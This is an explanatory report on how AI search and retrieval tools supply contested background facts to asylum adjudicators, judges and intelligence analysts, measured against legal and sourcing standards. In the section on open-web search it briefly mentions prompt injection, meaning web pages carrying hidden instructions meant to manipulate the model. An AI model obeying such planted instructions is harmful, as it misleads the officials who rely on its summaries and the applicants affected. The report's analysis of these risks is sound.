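# AI retrieval of contested background facts in adjudication and intelligence analysis

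## Background facts, the reports that supply them, and how AI search works

A background fact is a fact about general conditions in a place, such as how the police treat a minority or who controls a province. Asylum officers and judges need background facts to decide claims for protection, and intelligence analysts need them to advise governments. Few of these people can go and look, so they work from published reports, which conflict and go out of date. Some officers, judges and analysts now find those reports with AI tools that search a collection of documents, or the web, and generate a summary with citations.

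Suppose a woman from a religious minority applies for asylum. She tells the officer that a militia threatened to burn down her shop and that the police sent her away both times she went to them. The officer believes her. But her claim may still fail if she could live safely in her country's capital, so the decision depends heavily on whether the police there protect her minority from private violence. A foreign ministry reported two years ago that the capital's police had set up a unit to do this. A human rights organisation reported last spring that the unit had no staff. Since then, a pro-government newspaper has printed photographs of the unit making arrests.

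Suppose an intelligence analyst in a third country has to tell a minister whether that same militia still takes orders from the capital. The analyst has the state broadcaster's footage of commanders pledging loyalty, posts by exiles about a mutiny, and a think tank study from before the last change of government. Both questions concern a general condition that the person deciding cannot inspect, and the available accounts come from people with something at stake, writing at different times.

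### Facts about the person and facts about the country

The threats and the two visits to the police station are individual facts, and the main evidence for them is the woman's own testimony. What the police generally do is a background fact. Asylum authorities use the term country of origin information (COI) for published material on such conditions. *Researching Country of Origin Information* (2013), a training manual by ACCORD, the Austrian Red Cross's country information unit, requires that a COI source have no vested interest in the outcome of the individual claim. A journalist's photographs of the woman's street can therefore be both evidence and COI, but her own photographs of her shop are only evidence.

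ACCORD points out that an author with no stake in a particular claim may still want to make a point, and so may not be neutral. ACCORD's test is harder to apply to some reports. Samuel Hall, a research organisation, prepares what it calls COI reports to help asylum seekers' lawyers with their cases. Whether such a report passes the test presumably depends on whether Samuel Hall wrote it for one claimant or for anyone who might need it.

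Officials use background facts to check whether an applicant's account fits what others report and to judge what would happen if the person went back. An error can therefore make a truthful story look false and also make a real danger look small. A mistake about the woman's shop harms her, but a mistake about a background fact, such as the conduct of the police, can affect every applicant from her minority. Even so, COI does not settle a claim alone. ACCORD notes that a full and credible account may sometimes succeed without any COI, and the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, likewise says that COI supports decisions but does not dictate them.

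Some background facts, such as the name of a country's capital, are easy to establish, but others are hard, partly because outsiders lack access. Where a government jails journalists, an attack may leave no published record, and ACCORD warns officials not to treat the lack of reports as proof that nothing happened.

The UK Home Office's *Purpose, methodology and use (accessible)* (2026), which explains how British officials write their country reports, states that "all sources have a particular purpose, approach, perspective or agenda". It adds that news media and human rights organisations concentrate on abuses, so the number of reported incidents is a poor guide to how likely an incident is. For example, a suicide bombing gets extensive coverage even where bombings are rare.

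Conditions also change, so a source can become stale, meaning that its statements were true when made but no longer describe the present. The ministry's statement about the police unit, for example, may have been true two years ago.

People who agree about every incident may still disagree about what the incidents show together, because they divide the population differently. The Home Office gives the example of reported violence against LGBTI people that, on closer analysis, concerns trans women who sell sex. Its officials also compare five arrests at a protest of ten people with five arrests at a protest of 500,000. In the woman's case, the same reports could support different answers depending on whether one asks about her whole faith or only its shopkeepers, and about the whole capital or only its safer districts.

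### From witness to decision

ACCORD's manual sets out the steps between an event and the official who needs to know about it. Somebody has to see or hear of the event, think it worth passing on, and report it. The report has to become available in a language the reader understands. Then somebody has to find it and judge its quality. Information can be lost at every step, and even a good search tool can only find what got through the earlier ones.

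In the woman's case, information about the militia might start with a shopkeeper who tells a local activist about an attack. The activist tells a researcher from a non-governmental organisation (NGO), who publishes a report in English. A UN body cites the NGO, an embassy official cites the UN body in a government's annual human rights report, and a compiler in another country's asylum office quotes all three. The officer now has three respectable documents that all rest on one shopkeeper's account. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, and the Home Office uses the term "false corroboration" for several sources that cite the same original.

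The *Country of Origin Information Documentation Center White Paper* (2024), from the Temple Law Asylum Project and the Washington Office on Latin America, describes how the US State Department produces its annual human rights reports on 198 countries. Officials in each embassy write a draft, and a bureau in Washington edits it after consulting other offices in the department. The white paper describes the reports as a useful starting point but generally too thin for individual claims, and at worst politicised. It cites *Gramatikov v. INS*, a 1997 federal appeals case in which the judges noted a concern that the department plays down abuses by governments it wants good relations with.

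Asylum authorities employ researchers to compile such material. In Britain, the Home Office publishes Country Policy and Information Notes (CPINs), which combine country information with an assessment of whether a group is generally at risk. It updates each note roughly every two years, sets a cut-off date after which it adds nothing, and prefers sources published within two years of drafting. A note that is due for an update can therefore rest on material about four years old, even when the Home Office follows this schedule. The EUAA also states the period its reports cover; a recent one on Syria covers October 2025 to May 2026.

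Canada's researchers also answer single questions from decision-makers, usually within five to fifteen days, according to the white paper. Some answers rely on information from very few people. In the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Colombia*, a response about police and prosecution documents, the researchers pass on what one former prosecutor told them in correspondence. This is a sensible way to learn about Colombian documents, as long as anyone who later quotes the answer also says it came from a former prosecutor.

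Staffing limits how much of this work anyone can do. According to the white paper, which used figures from 2022 to 2024, the US unit had twelve researchers for some 760 asylum officers and 290 refugee officers, or one researcher for about 87 officers. Canada had fifty to sixty researchers.

The units also disagree about the researcher's role. ACCORD's researchers select and present passages and leave the conclusions to the decision-maker, while those at Landinfo, the Norwegian unit, are country experts who analyse the situation and give their own assessment. ACCORD's manual notes that the Norwegian approach requires specialised staff and that summarised information takes readers more effort to trace. An AI-generated summary gives the reader a synthesis made without a country specialist, whichever approach the unit had chosen.

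The final readers of these reports are asylum officers, judges and lawyers, who vary in how much searching they do themselves. ACCORD's *Assessment of Needs and Requirements* (2026), drawn up with ten other research units from Europe and New Zealand, describes some systems in which officials must use only their own unit's material and others in which they must do their own research. Both officials and researchers already use commercial AI search tools such as Perplexity and ChatGPT.

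### ecoi.net, a large collection

Much of this material is on ecoi.net, a free portal that ACCORD runs from Vienna. According to ACCORD's *What is ecoi.net?*, users can search the full text of more than 440,000 documents on 173 countries. Staff regularly cover over 160 sources and have added documents from more than 400 others. In a 2025 user survey that ACCORD reports in *Built to last* (2026), 47% of respondents worked for government authorities or courts, and 16% were lawyers or legal counsel for refugees and asylum seekers. Only 354 people completed the survey, so these percentages are rough. Immigration New Zealand describes portals of this kind as a "first port of call".

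ACCORD openly acknowledges that the ecoi.net collection is slanted. Staff give priority to the countries that most asylum seekers in Europe come from, and leave out some sources entirely for other countries. Most of the documents are in English. Staff prefer sources with a high reputation but admit less prestigious ones that add something. A specialist has judged each document relevant, which is very useful to know, but staff do not corroborate the contents.

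A date in a catalogue entry can be when a document was published or when it was added to the collection, and either can differ from the period the document covers. BBC News' *Three decades, one leader* (2025), an article on thirty years of one president's rule in Eritrea, was published on 20 June 2025 and added to the collection on 4 July. A tool that sorts by either date will treat everything in the article as news from the summer of 2025, including any material on the 1990s.

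### The same chain in intelligence

Open-source intelligence is intelligence work that uses publicly available material. It is older than the internet. The BBC has monitored foreign broadcasts since 1939, and the US government set up its own service in 1941. The chain looks much like the one above. When something happens in the border province, a state broadcaster, a local reporter or a resident with a phone publishes an account of it, and a commercial satellite may photograph the barracks. Collectors pick out what seems important and translate it. An analyst compares the pieces, writes an assessment, and passes it to somebody who may read only the first page.

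Intelligence analysis differs from asylum adjudication in ways that matter for AI search. An analyst may have secret reports to compare with the public ones, which an asylum officer usually lacks, but a foreign government may also publish a story so that analysts will find it. In the asylum case, the woman's lawyer can, at least in principle, look up the cited report and argue that it is out of date or about a different city. The people affected in the border province have no chance to challenge a classified briefing this way, so the analyst and the analyst's colleagues have to question the sources themselves.

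### How an AI search tool produces an answer

Most such tools use some form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first searches a collection for relevant passages. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then generates an answer from those passages. *Enhancing Country of Origin Information Research with AI* (Hallmann, Borchers and colleagues, June 2026), a technical report published for ACCORD, explains the steps for people who work with country information.

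**Splitting.** The software cuts each document into passages. Designers often start with a passage size of 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring passages commonly overlap by 10 to 20% so that less context is lost at the joins, but related statements can still be separated. Suppose an NGO wrote that the ministry had opened a protection unit, and a paragraph later that the unit had closed within the year. If the cut falls between the two statements, a search can return the opening without the closure. The publication date may be on the title page, forty pages from the passage, and unless the designers store it with each passage, the later steps cannot reliably take it into account.

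**Turning text into vectors.** A second model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. Hallmann and colleagues list current models that use between 1,024 and 3,072 numbers per passage. The user's question becomes a vector in the same way, and the software compares the two, typically by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

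Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and the double bars mean a vector's length. With only two numbers per vector, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.60, and ranks lower.

The score measures how similar two texts are in meaning. It has no separate term for the passage's date, whether its writer had been to the country, or who paid the writer. Two passages with nearly the same wording, one from 2019 and one from 2026, will get nearly the same score.

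**Ranking.** The software keeps the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten, and drops the rest. This is the most obvious place for source selection bias, a systematic difference between the sources a tool retrieves or relies on and the relevant sources that exist. If one government's reports happen to use the same vocabulary as officials' questions, those reports can fill most of the ten places. More advanced systems re-rank the passages with another model, or rewrite the question before searching. In one technique that Hallmann and colleagues describe, a model generates a hypothetical answer and the software searches for passages similar to it. This can find better matches, but if the hypothetical answer is that the police protect the minority, it could also tilt the search towards passages that agree.

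**Filling the context window.** The software puts the chosen passages and the question into a single prompt. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, and it ranges from several thousand tokens to a million or more. Even at 5,000 tokens per document, ecoi.net would come to over two billion tokens, so the software has to select passages before it calls the model. Models also tend to give less weight to material in the middle of a long prompt than to material at the beginning and end, so a passage can rank high enough to be included and still have little effect.

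**Generating the answer.** Designers can instruct the model to keep strictly to the passages or allow it more freedom. Either way, the model can fill gaps with what it learned in training, some of which is old. The wording can also differ from one run to the next. Hallmann and colleagues explain that this happens even with the randomness setting at zero, because of rounding and the way providers process requests in batches. Two officers who ask about the same police unit on the same morning may get different summaries.

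AI search systems attach citations in different ways. In a common design, the software numbers the passages in the prompt and the model generates a number after each sentence. In another, the model writes the text first and a separate step looks for passages that match it. A citation can fail on citation support, meaning the cited passage doesn't contain what the sentence claims, or on citation faithfulness, meaning the system didn't rely on that passage to produce the sentence. For example, a sentence that came from training data can cite a report that supports it but played no part in producing it. A reader can check support by opening the report, but can't tell from the report whether the system relied on it.

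### Closed collections, the open web and agents

The same pipeline behaves differently depending on what it searches. A closed collection is a fixed set of documents chosen by curators, and the tool cannot search outside it. The search tool that the UK Home Office built for its asylum staff uses a collection of this kind. A reader can usually find a cited document again, but the tool cannot find anything the curators left out. If they update the collection slowly, even its newest document may be out of date, and better ranking cannot fix that. A government note may also be out of date but remain officially in force until its scheduled update.

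With open-web search, the tool can reach this morning's local newspaper, but also propaganda, copies of copies, and pages with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the model, an attack known as prompt injection. A commercial search engine's ranking often determines which pages the model processes, and few users could say how that ranking works. Pages also change or vanish, so a citation that worked in March may lead nowhere by the time of an appeal in October. ACCORD warns in its 2026 assessment that fabricated content is harder to spot in open research than in answers from curated databases. This seems right, though ACCORD offers it as a general consideration, not a measured result.

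An agent is a system in which the model chooses each next step. Given the question about the police unit, it might search for the unit's name, retrieve a ministry press release, rate that as insufficient, search again in the local language, find the NGO report, and then generate an answer. This can find a source that a single search would miss, but it also adds decisions that nobody sees. Early results shape later queries, so a first page of ministry press releases can lead to more of them, and the agent stops when it rates the evidence as sufficient. Some adaptive systems skip retrieval when the model classifies a question as simple, and the answer is then only as current as the training data. The officer sees a few paragraphs and a handful of links, and would have to open the search log, if the tool keeps one, to find out what the agent left out.

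## What courts and asylum authorities require of a source

If the officer refuses the woman's claim because the capital's police supposedly protect her minority, she can appeal, and a judge will want to know where the officer got that information. "From the AI search tool" is not a good enough answer. The *Judicial practical guide on country of origin information*, which the EU's asylum agency published for judges in 2018, points out that databases and search engines are ways of reaching sources, not sources themselves. The agency had Google and Yahoo in mind, but the point seems to apply equally to a chatbot. The source is the NGO or the ministry, and a generated summary can have no more weight than the reports it is based on.

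### The professional standards

Researchers of country information take their standards mainly from ACCORD and the EUAA. ACCORD published its training manual in 2004 and revised it in 2013 and 2024. According to the notice *New Edition of COI Training Manual* (2024), the core standards of 2004 are now widely accepted. The EUAA's *Country of Origin Information (COI) Report Methodology* (2023) reissues a 2019 text. It binds the agency's own reports, and EU countries may adopt it for theirs. The British Home Office uses both sets of standards to select its country information, as it explains in *Purpose, methodology and use*.

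The EUAA's text is older than ChatGPT, so applying it to AI search takes some interpretation. The last column below lists what a tool would presumably have to show to meet each of the seven standards.

| Standard | What the EUAA means by it | What an AI search tool would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Close connection to the fact in question | It finds the documents about this group and this place, not just documents with similar wording |
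| Reliability | Trustworthiness on the matter | It tells the user who wrote a passage and how they knew |
| Objectivity | A basis in fact, not in prejudice, interest or speculation | Its selection does not favour one side, and it labels partisan sources |
| Accuracy | Precision, without distortion | Each sentence of the answer matches the passage it cites |
| Currency | The most recent information available | It tracks when somebody gathered the information, not only when somebody published it |
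| Traceability | A path back to the primary or original source | It leads the user to the first report of a claim, not the latest repetition |
| Transparency | Clarity about meaning and method | It discloses what it searched, what it found and which words a model generated |

The EUAA does not rank these standards, and researchers may use information that fails one of them if they say so. It gives the example of an insurgent group that reports truthfully that a battle took place but exaggerates the government's losses and plays down its own. A tool that excluded every biased source would miss the group's report of the battle, and one that repeated its casualty figures without a label would mislead users. The EUAA also does not accept a general ranking of sources. An international organisation may know more about human rights in general, and a local newspaper more about a particular event.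 A fixed credibility score for each publisher would be easy to program but would not meet the standard, because reliability depends on the question.

It can be hard to tell whether a source's information is current. Kanoulas (2025), in *Unlocking Artificial Intelligence's Potential in COI Research*, suggests that language models could scan publication dates, put newer sources first and warn researchers about old ones. This would help, but it would not catch old information in a new document. In the EUAA's example, a 2006 newspaper quotes a 2005 government report, which repeats a 2004 human rights report. Dates can also be misread when a source uses a different calendar. According to the EU's guide for judges, 1 January 2000 falls in the year 1992 of the Ethiopian calendar.

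ACCORD applies this standard strictly. In its summary, *COI Quality Standards according to the ACCORD Training Manual*, it allows only information that is correct and valid when the official makes the decision. So a tool that passed a test in March may still give outdated answers in October. Someone has to keep testing it, preferably with questions about places where conditions have just changed.

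The EUAA also has rules for what researchers must do when the evidence is thin or inconsistent. If they find nothing, they must say so and name the main sources they consulted. If they find only one source, they must describe it and consider whether the country has a free press and whether that source was uniquely placed to know. They must present contradictory information together, with an assessment of each source. A generated answer would have to do the same, so the tool would need to record its failed searches as well as its successful ones.

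The agency's worked example of a good synthesis uses six sources on how an insurgent group recruits fighters. It cites four of them for recruitment through local commanders and two for recruitment through village religious schools. A summary that only listed both methods would contain no false statement, but the reader couldn't tell which sources, or how many, supported each.

ACCORD also insists that researchers work independently of whoever will use the results, and not look for support for an existing decision or argument. The EU's guide likewise tells judges not to stop once they find information that supports one view. One way to test whether a tool favours the view implied by a question would be to ask it for evidence that the capital's police protect the minority, and then for evidence that they don't. The wording of the answers may differ, but if the tool finds the NGO's report only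 in response to the second question, an officer who asked only the first would miss it.

The guide also states that the policy conclusions in a CPIN should not count as evidence about the country, a distinction an AI tool could easily lose. A human reader can see which section a paragraph comes from, but a search tool that has cut the note into passages may retrieve the Home Office's conclusion that a group is generally safe and present it as one more report of safety. To prevent this, the designers would have to label each passage with the section it came from and show that label to the user.

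### How the European Court of Human Rights weighs reports

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that a state breaks Article 3 by deporting someone who faces a real risk of such treatment. To assess that risk, the judges have to weigh country reports.

The European Court of Human Rights set out its approach in *NA. v. The United Kingdom*, a 2008 case about a Tamil man from Sri Lanka. The Sri Lankan army had arrested him six times between 1990 and 1997 on suspicion of involvement with the Tamil Tigers, the separatist group then fighting the government. A British adjudicator refused his claim in 2003, partly because a ceasefire had made the authorities unlikely to still be interested in him. The ceasefire had collapsed by the time the Court gave judgment. The Court ruled that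 present conditions are decisive, and that it must take account of information that emerged after the last national decision. It found that deporting him would breach Article 3.

The Court looks at a source's independence, reliability and objectivity. For a report, it also considers the author's authority and reputation, how seriously the author investigated, whether the conclusions are consistent, whether other sources corroborate them, and whether the author was present in the country and able to gather information there. It gives more weight to a report that deals directly with the danger the applicant alleges. The UN refugee agency's position paper on Sri Lanka carried substantial weight but did not decide the case, because it described the risks to each ethnic group in broad terms and the judges had to assess the risk to one man at one airport.

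Evidence about that airport shows why the newest document is not always the best. In August 2006 the British High Commission wrote that the Sri Lankan authorities had a good IT system for tracking arrivals, and a British tribunal later found that airport police could consult computerised records. In January 2008, however, the High Commission wrote that Sri Lankan investigators there did not use computers. The Court declined to follow the newer letter because nothing corroborated it. A search tool that ranked by date would have put that letter first. To meet the Court's approach, a tool would also need to find the older letter and point out the contradiction.

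In *Sufi and Elmi v. the United Kingdom* (2011), a case about two Somali men, the Court considered how much weight to give anonymous sources. British officials had compiled a report on Somalia from interviews in Nairobi because they considered Somalia too dangerous to visit. They identified most interviewees only by phrases such as "a diplomatic source" or "an international NGO". The Court accepted that researchers cannot always visit a war zone and that sources may need anonymity, but it could not assess these sources' reliability without some description of what they did in the area. Evidence from anonymous sources can support other information, but the Court treats it with caution where it conflicts with the rest of the evidence. In this case, the Court gave it little weight where it was contradictory or unsupported.

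Summaries tend to drop phrases like "a diplomatic source" to save space. If a tool turns "a diplomatic source in Nairobi believed that the district was calm" into "the district was calm", the citation may still lead to a genuine government report, and the reader will have no reason to suspect that the claim rests on one unnamed person. Evidence would be needed that a tool keeps such qualifications when it summarises. This seems easy enough to test by giving it reports with anonymous sources and checking its answers.

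The third leading case, *J.K. and Others v. Sweden*, concerned an Iraqi couple and their son. The father had done business with Americans in Baghdad, and al-Qaeda had targeted the family. According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release, *General deterioration of security situation in Iraq entails a real risk*, the Court held by ten votes to seven that deporting them would breach Article 3. It accepted that Iraq was not so dangerous that nobody could be returned there, so the decision depended on the family's personal circumstances.

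Under *J.K.*, the Court treats past ill-treatment as a strong sign of future risk if the applicant's account is coherent, credible and consistent with reliable information about the country. The government must then dispel any doubts about that risk. The Court also expects national authorities to establish the general situation in the country on their own initiative, since they have better access to information than the applicant does. If a retrieval tool misses the one report that matches an applicant's story, the story may seem inconsistent with the country information, and the government may never have to answer it. The authority cannot simply reply that the applicant should have found the report.

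### Why one dissenting report can decide a case

A civil court usually decides what is more likely than not, but asylum law sets a lower standard. The European Court of Human Rights requires a real risk, and British courts speak of a reasonable degree of likelihood. The US Supreme Court suggested in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) that even a one-in-ten chance of persecution could make a fear well founded. British law has been stricter about some facts since 2022, and applicants now have to prove on the balance of probabilities that they actually fear persecution. The lower standard still applies to what would happen if they went back, including whether the police would protect them.

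This changes what a good summary is. Suppose the officer in the woman's case thinks there is a 70% chance that the ministry and the newspaper are right about the police unit, and that in that case her risk of serious harm is 1%. The officer gives a 30% chance to the NGO's account, in which the unit has no staff, and in that case puts the risk at 40%. The overall risk is then

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.127

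or almost 13%. Nearly all of it comes from the account the officer thinks is probably wrong. An AI-generated summary might state that most sources describe a functioning police unit. That would be true of the sources, but an officer who saw nothing else might reasonably put the risk at about 1% and refuse the claim.

Judges do not calculate like this, and the European Court has never put a figure on "real risk". The percentages above are invented, and nobody would know them in a real case. But the arithmetic shows that the disagreement is about how well founded the NGO's report is, which counting the sources on each side doesn't settle. If the officer had good reason to give the NGO's account only a 5% chance of being true, the overall risk would be about 3%, so the existence of a lone report is not enough to establish a real risk.

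The Court gives weight to corroboration, so the number of sources that agree does matter. The letter about the airport did not prevail partly because it was uncorroborated. But the Court also considers a source's presence in the country, the seriousness of its investigation and its directness. An NGO whose staff visited the police unit could do better on those three tests than five general surveys. A tool that reports only the majority view omits the information the judge would need to apply them.

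In Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025), three researchers argue that current AI models are badly suited to this kind of threshold. They write that models can find risks in large datasets but are much worse at judging whether one person faces a low-probability risk, and that language models tend to give an answer that may be made up instead of indicating uncertainty. The article makes its argument without an experiment and mainly concerns systems that would help to judge claims. A search tool has a more limited role, and the researchers think AI might usefully flag country information that is out of date or rests on doubtful sources.

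Still, because the threshold is low, a search tool is better tested on many questions where a single well-founded report disagrees with the rest. The test would measure how often that report appears in the tool's answer, with enough detail about its author and methods for an officer to judge it. Average accuracy is the wrong measure because a tool could score well by always reporting the majority view.

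### Access to the sources

Governments sometimes settle background facts in advance. Under EU law, a state can designate a country of origin as safe. Applicants from that country must then overcome a presumption that they need no protection, often in a faster procedure. On 1 August 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such designations in *Alace and Canpelli*. Italy had taken two Bangladeshi men to a detention centre in Albania and rejected their claims because an Italian statute listed Bangladesh as safe. The statute did not identify the information on which the listing was based.

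The Court held that a state may designate safe countries by statute, but that judges must be able to review whether the country meets the legal conditions. Both the applicant and the judge therefore need sufficient access to the sources behind the designation. Judges may also use information they have gathered themselves, as long as they check its reliability and let both sides comment on it. The Court added that, under the rules then in force, a state could not designate a country as safe if it was unsafe for particular groups. A newer EU regulation, which has applied since June 2026, allows exceptions for clearly identifiable groups.

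The ruling is about designations and doesn't mention AI, but its reasoning seems to apply there too. ACCORD's principles include equality of arms: decision-makers and applicants' legal advisers should have equal access to country information, and applicants must be able to comment on whatever a decision relies on. If an officer relies on an AI summary, the woman's lawyer would at least need the documents it cites. The lawyer would also have good reason to ask for the documents that the tool retrieved but left out of the summary, since only the full list would show that the search had found the NGO's report. It is unclear whether *Alace and Canpelli* entitles anyone to that list.

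Sources also have to remain accessible. The EU's guide for judges estimates that about 20% of web links stop working within two years, so a tool that searches the open web would need to save a dated copy of each page it used. Under the Court's reasoning, a judge who looks something up with an AI tool would have to show both sides what it found and give them a chance to reply.

A search can also leak information about the applicant. ACCORD requires researchers to protect any details that could identify the applicant, and above all to keep them from the alleged persecutor. An officer who types an applicant's street, trade and religion into a commercial chatbot has sent those details to a company. The operator would have to show where queries go, how long anyone keeps them, and whether an agent passes those details to the websites it visits.

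### Country guidance in Britain

In British appeals, a tribunal may already have decided the background fact. The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals from a lower tribunal, sometimes uses a case to examine conditions in a country in depth and designates the decision as country guidance. In 2007 its predecessor issued such a decision, *LP*, on Tamils returning to Sri Lanka. It listed twelve risk factors, including an arrest record, scars and relatives in the Tamil Tigers. The applicant in *NA* relied on nine. The tribunal had warned against using the factors as a checklist, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the list on that basis. The court stressed that several factors together can create a real risk even if none would alone.

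Country guidance is authoritative in later appeals that raise the same issue on the same or similar evidence. In *SG (Iraq)* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that judges and officials must follow it unless very strong grounds, supported by cogent evidence, justify departing from it. An applicant or the Home Office can therefore argue that conditions have changed, but needs evidence that meets this standard. The Upper Tribunal can also replace its own guidance, as it did for Sri Lanka in 2013, four years after the civil war ended.

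So a document can be out of date about the country and still bind the judge. A tool that sorts by date will place last week's news article above a binding decision, while one that sorts by authority will put the decision first and may rank the evidence that would justify departing from it too low to be noticed. A tool suited to British appeals would need to identify the guidance currently in force and the date of the evidence the tribunal considered, and then search separately for what has happened since.

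A lone dissenting report also has to be stronger when guidance exists. The NGO's report might be enough to establish a real risk if there were no guidance, but if the tribunal has already found that the police protect the minority, the report has to be strong enough to displace a finding that other judges reached after hearing witnesses and experts. Whether it is depends partly on whether the tribunal had similar reports before it, which users cannot learn from a search tool that covers only country reports and not the tribunal's decisions.

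### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest duties short of a ban on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, such as by assessing the reliability of evidence, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. In an EU country, the officer's and the judge's search tools would therefore both be high-risk by default. The Act does not bind British authorities.

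The Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because they perform only a preparatory task. Its preamble gives searching and indexing files as examples. ACCORD nevertheless doubts that makers of search tools can rely on the exception in asylum cases, because fundamental rights are at stake and it is unclear when a system stops being merely preparatory. Whether a tool qualifies probably depends largely on its output. A tool that returns a list of reports for the officer to read can reasonably be called preparatory. That is much harder to argue for a tool that generates a paragraph on whether the police protect the minority, since the asylum claim may fail on that point. The European Commission was supposed to clarify the matter in guidelines by 2 February 2026 but missed the deadline.

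Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works, make human oversight possible, pass a conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database. They must also keep automatic logs for at least six months. An applicant's lawyer could request these logs, but an asylum appeal can easily take longer than six months, so the record of the search might be gone by the hearing.

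None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, and papers from early 2026, including ACCORD's, still give that date. But the EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to asylum and court tools, and the second to AI built into products such as machinery. Until December 2027, an applicant challenging an AI-generated summary will have to rely on the older rules about evidence and access to sources.

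## What intelligence services require of a source

Colleagues and readers can check the analyst's briefing on the militia only if they know what its sources were. US intelligence agencies have detailed rules for describing sources, which they tightened after wrongly judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Suppose the analyst works under these rules, which are issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the body that coordinates the agencies.

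### Directive 206

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), known as Directive 206, sets the main rules on sources. It covers analysis that an agency sends to outside readers, if the agency has put that type of product on a central list. It does not cover an AI answer that an analyst only reads, even if the answer shapes what the analyst later writes.

Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly, and whenever a judgment, estimate, alternative hypothesis or confidence level depends on one. Each note gives the source's originator, an identifier that lets the reader find it, its title, its date, a page number if there is one, and its classification. If a web page's posting date is unknown, the analyst gives the date of access. If the source's relevance wouldn't be obvious to a reader who opened it, the analyst must explain it.

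Analysts may also list background reading, but they must keep it separate from the numbered notes. A numbered note therefore means that the analysis relied on that source, so Directive 206 in effect requires citation faithfulness as well as citation support. By that standard, a citation that an AI tool adds after generating the sentence is at best background reading.

The analyst must cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. If a news agency and a UN bulletin both repeat the exiles' posts about a mutiny, the analyst should cite the posts, so that the reader sees one source instead of three. A search tool may well return the bulletin instead, because a clear English paragraph can score higher than a post full of local slang. Someone would then have to follow the bulletin's references back to the posts to meet the requirement.

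The source descriptor, a short note on what affects a source's quality or credibility, gives readers most of what they need to judge the source. It can cover the source's access to the facts, motives, possible bias, expertise, possible deception, and the age of the information. Analysts should put the descriptor in the main text where possible. They also need one when the information is much older than the publication, so a reader of the think tank study would learn that it describes the militia before the last change of government.

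Analysts have to take the descriptor for a secret or diplomatic source from the source document and explain any substantial change, but they can write their own for most public sources. An AI tool could generate a plausible descriptor for the exiles' posts in a second, but there would be no earlier description to compare it with, so someone would have to find out who the exiles are.

Directive 206 also strongly encourages, but does not require, a source summary statement. This statement briefly assesses the sources as a group, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which of them matter most to the main judgments, and which corroborate or contradict each other. The EUAA expects something similar from researchers who find contradictory information.

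If a source may change or disappear, such as a social media post, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. If the product's judgments are meant to hold for a stated period, the agency must keep the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. In a crisis, an agency can send out a product without full sourcing, but must reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days.

These rules all concern the sources an analyst used and place far fewer requirements on how the analyst searched for them. Directive 206 discourages exhaustive lists of sources, and analysts may not list background reading solely to show how widely they looked. A product could therefore comply fully with Directive 206 and still depend on a badly skewed search. The EUAA, by contrast, requires researchers who find nothing to name the main sources they consulted.

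### Directive 203

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Directive 203, partly fills this gap. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available relevant information. It also requires analysts to follow nine tradecraft standards, the first of which is to describe sources as Directive 206 requires. Analysts must also consider contrary information and identify important gaps in what they know. An analyst who had read only the state broadcaster's reports would not meet these requirements, even with good endnotes.

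Several of the other tradecraft standards are hard for a generated summary to meet. Analysts must separate what sources report from their own assumptions and judgments, and assess plausible alternatives, particularly where an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They must also explain whether a judgment differs from the agency's earlier published ones, which an AI tool can't do without access to them.

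Directive 203 also defines words for probability. "Likely" and "probable" mean 55 to 80%, for example, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%. Analysts must keep likelihood separate from their confidence in the basis for a judgment, and may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. One can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. If an AI summary says that the militia "likely" answers to the capital, the word may come from a newspaper, where it has no fixed meaning.

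### The Admiralty Code

Some services use grades as well as, or instead of, descriptions. The best-known system is the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed around the start of the Second World War and NATO later adopted. It gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
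|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The two grades are supposed to be independent, because a source's honesty doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. The exiles' posts might get F3, since the analyst doesn't know the exiles but finds a mutiny possible. If the state broadcaster admitted that a garrison had rebelled, the analyst might grade the report D2, because the broadcaster is not usually reliable but has no obvious reason to invent this.

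People do not use the code's two scales as intended. This limits its value in a search tool, even though software can store a letter and a number with each passage more easily than a paragraph of caveats. In *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (1968), Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the grades that US Army personnel gave to reports. Nearly nine in ten of the pairs matched, as in B2 or C3. This does not prove that the graders confused the scales, because reliable sources do tend to provide true information. Still, a second grade adds little if it almost always matches the first.

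In Samet's *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975), US Army officers estimated the probability that reports with various grades were true. They differed widely on what the same grade meant. When they saw both a letter and a number, the number influenced them much more.

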